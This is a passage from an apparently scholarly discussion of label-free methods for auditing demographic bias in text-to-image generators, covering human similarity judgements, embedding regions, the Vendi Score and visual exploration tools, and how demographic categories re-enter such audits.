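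A better check would be to have the audited generator make equal numbers of pictures from the prompts "a male CEO" and "a female CEO", then average their association scores. If the generator follows the prompts, this average, rather than zero, is what an even mix of male and female CEOs would score with that encoder.

### Learning similarity from people

Another option is to ask people which faces look alike. For *A View From Somewhere*, Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023) collected 638,180 such judgements from 1,645 annotators, who saw three faces at a time and chose the one that looked least like the other two. The researchers told annotators to ignore pose, expression, lighting, accessories and background.

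Annotators never have to name a category in this task. The third face also provides context, so changing it reveals which features people use to compare the other two. For example, a younger and an older woman may look alike next to an older man because both are women, but next to a younger man, the older woman may seem the odd one out. The 4,921 photographs allow nearly 20 billion combinations of three faces, and the annotators judged 0.003 per cent of them.

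Andrews and colleagues trained a network to turn each face into an embedding $w$ with no negative values. In the version that accounts for differences between annotators, annotator $a$ also has a mask $m_a$, a list of weights between 0 and 1 that represents how much each dimension of the embedding matters to that person. The similarity of faces $i$ and $j$ for annotator $a$ is

$$\text{sim}_a(i,j) = \sum_d m_{a,d}^2 \, w_{i,d} \, w_{j,d}$$

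and the probability that the annotator picks $k$ as the odd one out is

$$p(k \mid a) = \frac{e^{\text{sim}_a(i,j)}}{e^{\text{sim}_a(i,j)} + e^{\text{sim}_a(i,k)} + e^{\text{sim}_a(j,k)}}$$

The more alike the other two faces are, the more likely $k$ is to be the odd one out.

In an invented example with only two dimensions, one for looking feminine and one for looking older, a young woman has the embedding (2, 0), an older woman (2, 2) and an older man (0, 2). For an annotator with the mask (1, 0.5), the two women have a similarity of 4, the two older people 1, and the young woman and older man 0. The model gives a 94 per cent probability that this annotator picks the man as the odd one out. For an annotator with the mask (0.5, 1), it gives the same probability of picking the young woman.

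The network could use up to 128 dimensions, but training penalised it for using many, and 22 remained in the version without masks. The 22 are not an exact count of the ways faces differ, because eight nearly duplicated another dimension, repeated training runs gave different numbers, and a stronger penalty would have left fewer.

### Comparison with ready-made encoders

The version without masks correctly predicted 61.9 per cent of the judgements that Andrews and colleagues had set aside for validation, where guessing would get a third right. To find out how much better a model could do, they showed 1,000 new combinations of the same faces to 22 to 25 annotators each. The most common answer received 65.5 per cent of the votes on average, which is the highest score possible on this test for a model that predicts the same answer for everyone. The version without masks scored 62.0 per cent.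 A version with masks scored 67.4 per cent, and it could exceed that limit because it takes account of who is judging.

They also tested encoders trained for other purposes, both on these combinations and on 56 new faces:

| What the encoder learned from | Same faces | New faces |
|---|---|---|
| Human similarity judgements, no masks | 62.0% | 57.5% |
| Gender, age and ethnicity labels (FairFace) | 55.9% | 51.9% |
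| 40 yes-or-no attributes (CelebA) | 52.1% | 48.9% |
| Individual identities (trained with ArcFace) | 51.6% | 46.1% |
| A billion unlabelled Instagram pictures (one of four versions) | 48.1% | 44.4% |
| Unlabelled pictures without people (DINO) | 43.2% | 41.8% |

The network in the first row has an advantage in the "same faces" column because it was trained on judgements about those faces. But it also did best on the new faces, so people's judgements contain information that the other encoders lack.

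Of the ready-made encoders in the table, the one trained on demographic labels came closest to human judgement. Even a cruder version that kept only the predicted categories matched 51.7 per cent of the human answers for the original faces, about the same as the face-recognition encoder. Much of what people notice when they compare faces therefore seems to overlap with gender, age and ethnicity. Andrews and colleagues did not include CLIP or BLIP, the encoders used in most audits of image generators, so the table doesn't show how closely those encoders agree with people.

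### The categories behind the judgements

Andrews and colleagues say that they "avoid problematic semantic labels altogether". Their annotators labelled nobody, but the researchers used labels when choosing which faces to show them. They divided a larger collection of photographs into 56 groups by ethnicity, gender and age, then sampled from each group with equal probability. A FairFace model had estimated ethnicity, and crowdworkers had supplied the gender and age labels.

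They had a good reason to do this, because the network can learn only differences that are present in the photographs. If nearly all the faces had been white, the annotators would have had few chances to use ethnicity in their judgements. But the supposedly label-free measure was therefore learned from photographs whose variety was defined by inferred labels. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that self-reported labels would have been better, and suggest choosing people from different countries instead.

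Categories also reappeared in the results. Andrews and colleagues showed people the faces sorted by their value on each dimension and asked what changed from one end to the other. Several dimensions matched common demographic groups, including "male", "female", "black", "white", "east asian" and "elderly", while others matched features such as a wide face, balding or facial hair. Two matched smiling and neutral expressions, so the annotators had evidently not followed the instruction to ignore expression.

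The sampling alone can't explain the demographic dimensions, since annotators who ignored gender would have given the network no reason to learn it. But people might rely on different categories with other sets of faces. A second study with faces sampled without regard to labels would help show how much the sampling contributed.

When Andrews and colleagues used these dimensions to predict labels in other datasets, the dimensions worked about as well as purpose-built classifiers, though the researchers say they don't condone classifying people by gender or race. An auditor could avoid classifying anyone by recording only how values on the "female" dimension are distributed. In a similar test, Andrews and colleagues made 100 sets of 100 photographs with different proportions of two groups and calculated the average similarity within each set using only the relevant dimension. The scores correlated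 strongly with the true imbalance. An auditor can therefore use a similarity score to detect an uneven split, at least in photographs, but someone first has to choose the dimension for the attribute.

### Differences between annotators

Andrews and colleagues used the masks to test whether it matters who does the judging. They randomly swapped the annotators for the judgements about the new faces, so that the model used somebody else's mask for each answer. Its accuracy fell from 61.7 to 52.8 per cent, which is below the 57.5 per cent for the version without masks.

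They then tried to predict annotators' backgrounds from their masks, comparing the two largest groups for each characteristic, such as Americans and Indians for nationality. For nationality and ancestry, a simple classifier achieved an AUC of 86 to 88 per cent. This is the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, and chance would give 50 per cent. The groups must therefore have differed systematically in how they judged faces. Culture may explain this, but so could differences in how the groups approached the task, such as how often they followed the instruction to ignore expression.

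Averaging over all annotators gives more weight to groups with more annotators, and Andrews and colleagues say that theirs were demographically imbalanced. Two faces that are nearly identical in the resulting embeddings might look quite different to people from a group with few annotators. The embeddings could also make a generator's images of that group seem more alike than its members would judge them to be. An auditor who collects similarity judgements should therefore recruit people from the groups the images depict and report their answers separately.

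### Narrowing an encoder to people

The odd-one-out study used cropped faces, so it can't cover clothing, wheelchairs or body shape. Srinivasan, Schumann and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized People Diversity*, wanted a measure that included such features but ignored the setting. They designed it to make search results more varied, and called it PATHS:

1. They started with CoCa, an encoder trained on images and text, whose embeddings have 1,408 entries.
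2. A language model listed 100 nouns for people, such as "bride" and "doctor", and adjectives such as "Buddhist". The researchers computed text embeddings for combinations of the two and found the 12 directions along which the adjectives made the most difference.
3. They repeated this with places, as in "bride at the beach", to remove information about the background.
4. They adjusted the result to match people's judgements of which images showed similar people.

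After the third step, a simple classifier could still distinguish people well, for example female from male doctors. Its average AUC was 91 per cent, compared with 97 per cent on the original embeddings. For differences unrelated to the person, such as whether the setting was indoors or outdoors, the AUC fell from 96 to 80 per cent. The 12 directions therefore kept most of the information about people, but also a good deal about the setting. An auditor who used them at this stage would still measure some diversity in images of identical men in different rooms.

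The method that Srinivasan and colleagues call label-free doesn't require demographic labels for any image, but its adjectives still specify demographic categories. A focus group of 18 experts chose to prioritise gender expression, body type, disability, nationality, age, religion and sexual orientation. Race isn't on the list, although nationality and religion may capture some of it. Adding another attribute is easier than with a fixed set of labels, because it requires only a few more words and no new image labels.

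### The effect of naming an attribute

When people judge a whole set of images, they also need to know which kind of variety to look for. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested this with ten pairs of a subject and an attribute, such as flowers and colour. For each pair they generated three kinds of set:

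- the same flower in different colours
- different flowers in the same colour
- different flowers in different colours

Colour was the attribute of interest, so the first and third sets were meant to be equally diverse, and more diverse than the second. (The paper misstates which two sets should be equal, but only this reading fits its other rules.) Raters compared two sets at a time and could choose either one, call them equally diverse, or say they could not answer.

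With four images per set, raters gave the intended answer in 30.0 per cent of cases when the question didn't name the attribute and 82.5 per cent when it did. With eight images per set, the figures were 26.7 and 53.3 per cent. Asking raters to first count the different colours raised the 53.3 per cent figure to 77.9 per cent.

The 30.0 per cent accuracy shows that "Which set is more diverse?" is an ambiguous question, not that people are bad at judging diversity. A careful rater who considered everything would probably find roses in many colours about as diverse as many kinds of red flower, and the third set more diverse than either. Only one of these three judgements matches the intended answer, so this rater would score about 33 per cent if all three comparisons were equally common. The same question about pictures of CEOs could lead one rater to compare genders and another to compare offices.

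### How well the Vendi Score agrees with raters

Albuquerque and colleagues then compared five generators on 86 pairs of subjects and attributes. The 20 raters, who now counted first, agreed closely with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was above 0.8 in every comparison of two generators.

The Vendi Score agreed with the raters about which set was more diverse about 65 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent, because the researchers left out sets that the raters considered equally diverse. Agreement rose to about 80 per cent for the quarter of the data in which the raters' counts differed by more than four. The score therefore detected large differences in diversity fairly well but was often wrong about smaller ones.

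Similar Vendi Scores were also a poor indication that raters considered two sets equally diverse. The AUC for identifying these ties was below 60 per cent with every encoder the researchers tried, so two generators with nearly equal scores may still differ clearly in the attribute that matters.

Naming the attribute helped the raters much more than it helped the encoders. Some encoders accept a question along with the image, so the researchers compared relevant questions, such as "What is the color of the apple?", with irrelevant ones, such as "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" The relevant questions gave no consistent improvement, which suggests that the text had little effect on these embeddings.

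This casts some doubt on whether the question about appearance that Luccioni and colleagues gave BLIP had its intended effect. BLIP wasn't among the encoders tested, and it may respond to questions better. An auditor can check by repeating the analysis with an irrelevant question. If the regions hardly change, the original question isn't focusing the embeddings on the person.

These results may not hold for pictures of people. The prompts covered food and drink, nature, and human-made objects, and the instruction for generating them excluded people. Albuquerque and colleagues suggest that future studies could use their method to measure demographic diversity without classifiers. But raters would have to count, for example, the ethnicities in a set of eight portraits, which means mentally sorting the people by ethnicity even if they write down only the total.

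Human judges would probably also agree less about people than they did about objects. When two annotators judged perceived race or ethnicity in photographs for *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, their Cohen's kappa was only 0.654.

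## Which biases appear without labels, and where categories return

Suppose that one generator puts 90 per cent of its pictures of CEOs in a region linked to "White man" prompts and 10 per cent in a region linked to "Black woman" prompts. Another generator does the reverse. Both have the same entropy:

$$-(0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 0.469 \text{ bits}$$

The entropy sum has one term per region, and each term depends only on that region's share of the images, so swapping the regions' names leaves the total unchanged. If 24 regions all have different shares, those shares can be assigned to the regions in 24! (about 6 × 10²³) ways, all with the same entropy.

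The same argument applies to the other Hill numbers and to the deviation from equal shares in DALL-Eval. The Vendi Score doesn't use regions, but it has the same limitation because it depends only on the similarities between images. If an auditor replaced the white men with Black women and vice versa, and every pairwise similarity stayed the same, the score wouldn't change.

A score alone can therefore show that a generator's output is narrow, but not who is missing. In the March 2023 version of *Stable Bias*, for example, images of "pleasant" and "stubborn" workers had almost equal entropies, 1.66 and 1.64 bits. But 65 per cent of the "pleasant" images and 77 per cent of the "stubborn" ones fell into regions where "man" was the most common gender word.

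Comparing shares region by region recovers some of the missing information. The total variation distance between the two generators of CEOs is 0.8, so an auditor could tell that they draw different pictures even if the regions were identified only by number. But the auditor has to know what the regions contain to find out which generator rarely draws Black women. Liu and colleagues report two separate results for each of their criteria: the normalised entropy, which they call the bias intensity, and the largest cluster, which they call the bias direction.

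Luccioni and colleagues generated 210 pictures of laboratory technicians with each of their three generators. None of DALL-E 2's fell into the region whose most common prompt words were "woman" and "Black". With 210 images, the true share could still plausibly be as high as 1.4 per cent, but naming the region by those words links the result to a particular group.

### What each bias requires

| Bias | Label-free method | What it can detect | What the auditor must add |
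|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow output | Regions, Vendi Score | Images that fill few regions or look alike | A look at what the images have in common |
| Differences between professions | Regions, word counts | Different shares of the same regions, or different words | A check that the people differ, and not only their uniforms |
| A default close to one identity | Distances to images from identity prompts | Which of the chosen identities is closest | The identities, and a correction for how alike each reference set is |
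| Sameness within a group | Similarity within one prompt's images | Images that are unusually alike | Photographs of real people for comparison, and labels if the prompts don't define the group |
| Under-representation of a named group | Regions | Few images in regions linked to the group's prompts | A rule linking regions to groups, and an expected share |
| Departure from a census | None on its own | Nothing | The census categories, and a way to sort regions or images into them |
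| Absence of a group smaller than a region | Regions | Usually nothing | Prompts that name the group, and smaller regions |
| Absence of an identity with no visible sign | None | Nothing | Evidence from outside the images |

Label-free methods are best at detecting narrow output and differences between professions, because an auditor can detect both before naming any category. The differences may have little to do with who the people are. Luccioni and colleagues noticed firefighters in red suits and nurses in blue scrubs when they browsed their images, and such colours could separate two professions even if the images showed the same people in both.

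Wu and colleagues found the masculine default with two different text encoders, so it isn't specific to one of them. But a test of the default can only find identities that the auditor thought to include. Someone who compares "person" only with "man" and "woman" won't learn whether the default person is also young or thin. To find associations that nobody specified in advance, Zeng and colleagues also cluster a varied collection of captions.

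Small groups are hard to detect because they share a region with other people. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that 24 regions can't cover their 68 combinations of identity phrases. An average region contains 85 reference images, while each identity prompt supplied only 30. Suppose a group makes up 1 per cent of a profession's images and belongs to a region that receives 12 per cent of them. If the generator stopped drawing that group and drew people from other regions instead, the region's share would fall to 11 per cent. With 210 images, the standard error of that share is 2.2 percentage points, so the auditor would almost certainly miss the change.

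Generating more images doesn't help an auditor measure the diversity of identities with no visible sign, such as most people's sexual orientation. If a generator draws "a gay accountant" differently from "an accountant", the difference shows which visible features it associates with "gay". It doesn't show how many of the ordinary accountants are gay, and that question has no answer because they are not real people. Wan and colleagues warn that diverse images don't guarantee inclusion, meaning users' own sense of being represented, and mention a study by Ungless and colleagues of how non-binary people prefer image generators to depict them. Auditors have to ask people whether they feel represented, because no similarity score measures it.

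### Five points of entry

Categories make up much of what the auditor has to add. They can enter a label-free audit through the prompt list, the encoder's training, the sampling of reference images, the naming of regions and the benchmark.

The prompt list limits which regions can form, because regions form only around images that someone requested. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that their gender words omit terms relevant to trans people's experiences and to gender outside the United States. No region will represent those terms, even if the generators can depict them.

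An encoder brings in categories from the captions or labels it was trained on. In *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models*, Eschner, Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to search pictures of men and women for "a black person". None of the pictures showed anyone with dark skin, and the best match was a silhouette. Captions use "black" for both a colour and a group of people, which may be why CLIP matched the phrase to a silhouette.

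The sampling of reference images can depend on labels even when the measurement doesn't. Andrews and colleagues object that lists of labels often don't let a person belong to more than one group, which erases people of mixed ethnicity. They cite the FairFace dataset as an example, although they used a FairFace model to choose the faces for their own work.

Categories also return when an auditor names regions and groups them. The NeurIPS version of *Stable Bias* counts four regions towards "woman", and these received 25.5 per cent of all profession images. In one of the four, "non-binary" is more common than "woman". Leaving that region out would lower the total to 22.8 per cent without changing any images or regions.

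Finally, categories return through the benchmark. *Stable Bias* compares its images with US labour statistics that have only two genders. In one region, which received 1.3 per cent of the profession images, "non-binary" is the only leading gender phrase. The region doesn't count towards "woman", so the comparison groups its images with the men. The statistics also record how workers describe themselves, while the regions reflect how generated people look.

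A label-based audit has the same problem with its benchmark. Mucher and colleagues point out that "Hispanic" is an ethnicity and that Hispanic people can look like members of any racial group. Their classifier still had to label people who might be both Hispanic and White as one or the other.

### How later papers describe the regions

Luccioni and colleagues write that placing an image in a region is "different from assigning it a predefined identity characteristic" because every region contains images from several identity phrases, and there are far fewer regions than combinations of phrases.

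Later papers have often ignored this distinction. Wan and colleagues write that Luccioni and colleagues reported the regions' shares "to infer attributes" and used BLIP "to detect the genders" of the people in the images. Mucher and colleagues describe a study that used embeddings to classify people as white or non-white, then say that Luccioni and colleagues took a similar approach "to find clusterings of different races".

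These descriptions of the procedure are inaccurate. BLIP answered an open question about appearance, and more than half of its answers contained no gender word. The largest region can't correspond to a single race, because its four most common ethnicity phrases include "Latinx" as well as "White" and "Caucasian".

But Luccioni and colleagues blur the distinction in their abstract. In their results section, they report that the generators under-represented regions associated with the words "woman" and "Black", but in the abstract they write that the generators "under-represent marginalized identities". Eschner and colleagues repeat the abstract's claim in almost the same words. Someone who read only the abstract would reasonably assume that the researchers had counted people by identity.

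Mucher and colleagues aren't consistent about this. In a table of earlier audits, they mark *Stable Bias* as not comparing specific racial groups with demographic data. But *Stable Bias* did compare the share of images in the "Black" regions with the share of Black workers. That is a comparison of racial groups only if a region counts as a racial group.

Wan and colleagues' survey also shows how hard it is to sort methods into those that classify people and those that don't. It covers a method by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues that detects features such as trousers and compares how often they appear for prompts with and without a gender word. Wan and colleagues note that the method doesn't directly classify gender, but they list it among the classification-based methods.

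### When the viewer does the sorting

Another way to avoid labels is to show people the images and let them draw their own conclusions. Luccioni and colleagues built several tools for this, including the Diffusion Bias Explorer, which displays different generators' pictures of the same profession. They first noticed that the pictures of CEOs looked alike while using it.

The Average Face Comparison Tool finds the faces in a profession's images, aligns them by their features and averages them into one picture. A blurrier picture suggests that the faces vary more. The tool doesn't classify anyone, but a viewer who sees the average CEO as a white man is classifying that face by race and gender.

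An average can also hide a minority. If ten of a hundred faces are women's, they contribute only a tenth of each pixel's value, so the average would probably still look like a man. The average of an even mix of men and women could look much like the average of a set of androgynous people, although it would probably be blurrier.

Two more tools let the viewer pick an image and browse others with similar colours or a similar structure. To compare structure, the program extracts small visual patterns from the images, groups them into a vocabulary, and compares images by which of these patterns they contain. The vocabulary doesn't depend on an outside training dataset, so this tool avoids one of the five points of entry. Luccioni and colleagues found it useful for spotting repeated details such as stereotypical headdresses.

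Eschner and colleagues' tool, called ViBEx, combines browsing with measurement. It works as follows:

1. The user chooses two anchor concepts, such as "woman" and "man", and the generator makes 50 images of each.
2. The user looks through the images and enters test concepts, such as "smiling".
3. CLIP compares each test concept with every image, and the tool colours the concept according to which anchor's images match it better.
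4. The user inspects plots of the individual images and decides whether the difference is a bias.

The user can also reverse the question by having the generator make five images of "a smiling person" and using CLIP to compare them with the words "woman" and "man".

The anchor words have to be chosen carefully. Stable Diffusion 3, a 2024 generator, drew people with their faces painted white when the prompt included "white", so Eschner and colleagues used "Caucasian" instead.

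The score behind the colours needs care too. The tool rescales each cosine from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1 and averages the results for each anchor. With equal numbers of images, the formula simplifies to

$$P(c_1 \mid t) = \frac{\bar{s}_1}{\bar{s}_1 + \bar{s}_2}$$

where $\bar{s}_1$ and $\bar{s}_2$ are the average similarities of the test concept $t$ to the images for the two anchors. If the average cosines were 0.30 for women and 0.22 for men, the rescaled values would be 0.65 and 0.61, and the score for "woman" would be 0.52. Eschner and colleagues call this a probability, but it isn't the share of smiling people who are women. It could stay near 0.5 even if every woman smiled and no man did.

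Four experts in AI, media ethics and digital humanism tried ViBEx on Stable Diffusion 3. Three of them compared women with men and listed 20 possible biases, including associations of beauty and bright colours with women and of happiness with men. Eschner and colleagues then checked 20 of the experts' findings by generating 50 new images for each and classifying the faces with FairFace, which reintroduced demographic labels.

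FairFace confirmed all four findings from the reversed question, but it didn't confirm most of the other associations with women. For those concepts, the new images showed mainly men. Eschner and colleagues suggest this happened because Stable Diffusion 3 tends to draw men in general.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that bare shoulders appear in 30 per cent of the images of women and 10 per cent of the images of men. In a set with equal numbers of both, 75 per cent of the people with bare shoulders are women. If the generator draws men 80 per cent of the time when the prompt leaves gender open, women make up only 43 per cent of the people with bare shoulders (0.06/(0.06 + 0.08)). The expert would be right that bare shoulders are more common in images of women, even though the classifier correctly found that most people with bare shoulders are men.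 The failed confirmations therefore don't show that the experts imagined the differences.

The experts noticed things that an automated method missed. TIBET, which uses a language model to propose possible biases from the prompt alone, covered only half of the 24 concepts that the experts listed for gender and location, missing "happy" and "bright colors", for example. This is a good reason to let people look at the images, but Eschner and colleagues acknowledge that users may find what they expect. They also argue that the user should decide what counts as a bias, since a difference such as men having beards may be harmless. Others can check these decisions only if the user records them.

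### Whether moving the categories helps

One verdict on label-free methods is that they only move the labels. For any claim about a group's share, this is arithmetically correct. Luccioni and colleagues' share of images in "woman" regions is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[r(i) \in W]$$

where $r(i)$ is the region of image $i$, $W$ is the set of regions that count towards "woman", and the bracket equals 1 if the image is in one of them and 0 otherwise. A classifier that labelled every image in those regions "woman" would produce exactly the same number. The labels are still in the sum, even though nobody wrote them down.

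The opposing view is that attaching categories to groups of images is better than attaching them to individuals. The strongest reason is that the auditor can put off naming the groups. Entropy and comparisons between professions don't use $W$, so a mistake in $W$ can't affect them. An auditor who only wants to know whether images of CEOs and nurses fall into different regions never has to decide which regions represent women.

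Naming regions also makes the decisions easier to review. *Stable Bias* has 30,660 profession images per generator (210 for each of 146 professions), but a critic has to examine only 24 regions. A critic who thinks a region shouldn't count towards "woman" can subtract its share from the total. This works only because Luccioni and colleagues published the regions' shares and most common phrases. A label-based audit that published its classifier's probabilities would allow something similar.

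However, leaving the labels implicit makes their errors harder to measure. Mucher and colleagues compared their classifier with two human reviewers, so readers know that its "Hispanic" labels are unreliable. Luccioni and colleagues do not report how often viewers would see a woman in an image from a "woman" region.

The gain therefore seems real for detecting narrow output and differences between professions, and small for measuring a group's share. For shares, an auditor could combine the approaches by showing viewers a random sample from each region and recording what they see. The estimated share of women would be

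$$\hat{p} = \sum_{r} w_r\,\hat{p}_r$$

where $w_r$ is region $r$'s share of all the images and $\hat{p}_r$ is the proportion of its sample that viewers perceive as women. With 20 images from each of 24 regions, this takes 480 labelled images per generator instead of 30,660. It also replaces the yes-or-no rule for regions with a measured proportion. A region whose images look like women half the time would contribute half its share.

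### What an auditor should disclose

Each point of entry involves choices that can change the result, so readers need to know what the auditor chose. An audit of this kind should report:

- every identity phrase, the number of reference images for each, and any other wordings the auditor tried. Luccioni and colleagues, for example, chose "Photo portrait of" over several alternatives because it gave the most realistic images;
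- the encoder's exact version and training data, and the main results with a second encoder;
- how the auditor selected the reference images, including any labels used to balance them;
- each region's size, its most common phrases, the generators its reference images came from, and the rule that links it to a group, with results under at least one other rule;
- the benchmark's categories, how people were assigned to them, and which regions have no counterpart;
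- the smallest change in a group's share that the audit could have detected.

The auditor should also give the generator's version and the dates of the test. Luccioni and colleagues could use DALL-E 2 only through OpenAI's servers, so they couldn't be sure the model was the same from one day to the next.

Finally, readers should know who looked at the images. Wan and colleagues ask researchers to define terms such as "gender" and to describe how their own backgrounds might affect their judgement. Luccioni and colleagues do some of this by stating that none of them has a primary academic background in the relevant social sciences, and that they have no first-hand experience of many of the identities they refer to.

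Luccioni and colleagues found that none of DALL-E 2's 210 pictures of laboratory technicians fell into the region whose reference prompts most often contained "woman" and "Black". The regions alone can't establish that DALL-E 2 doesn't depict Black women as laboratory technicians, which is a claim about the people depicted.
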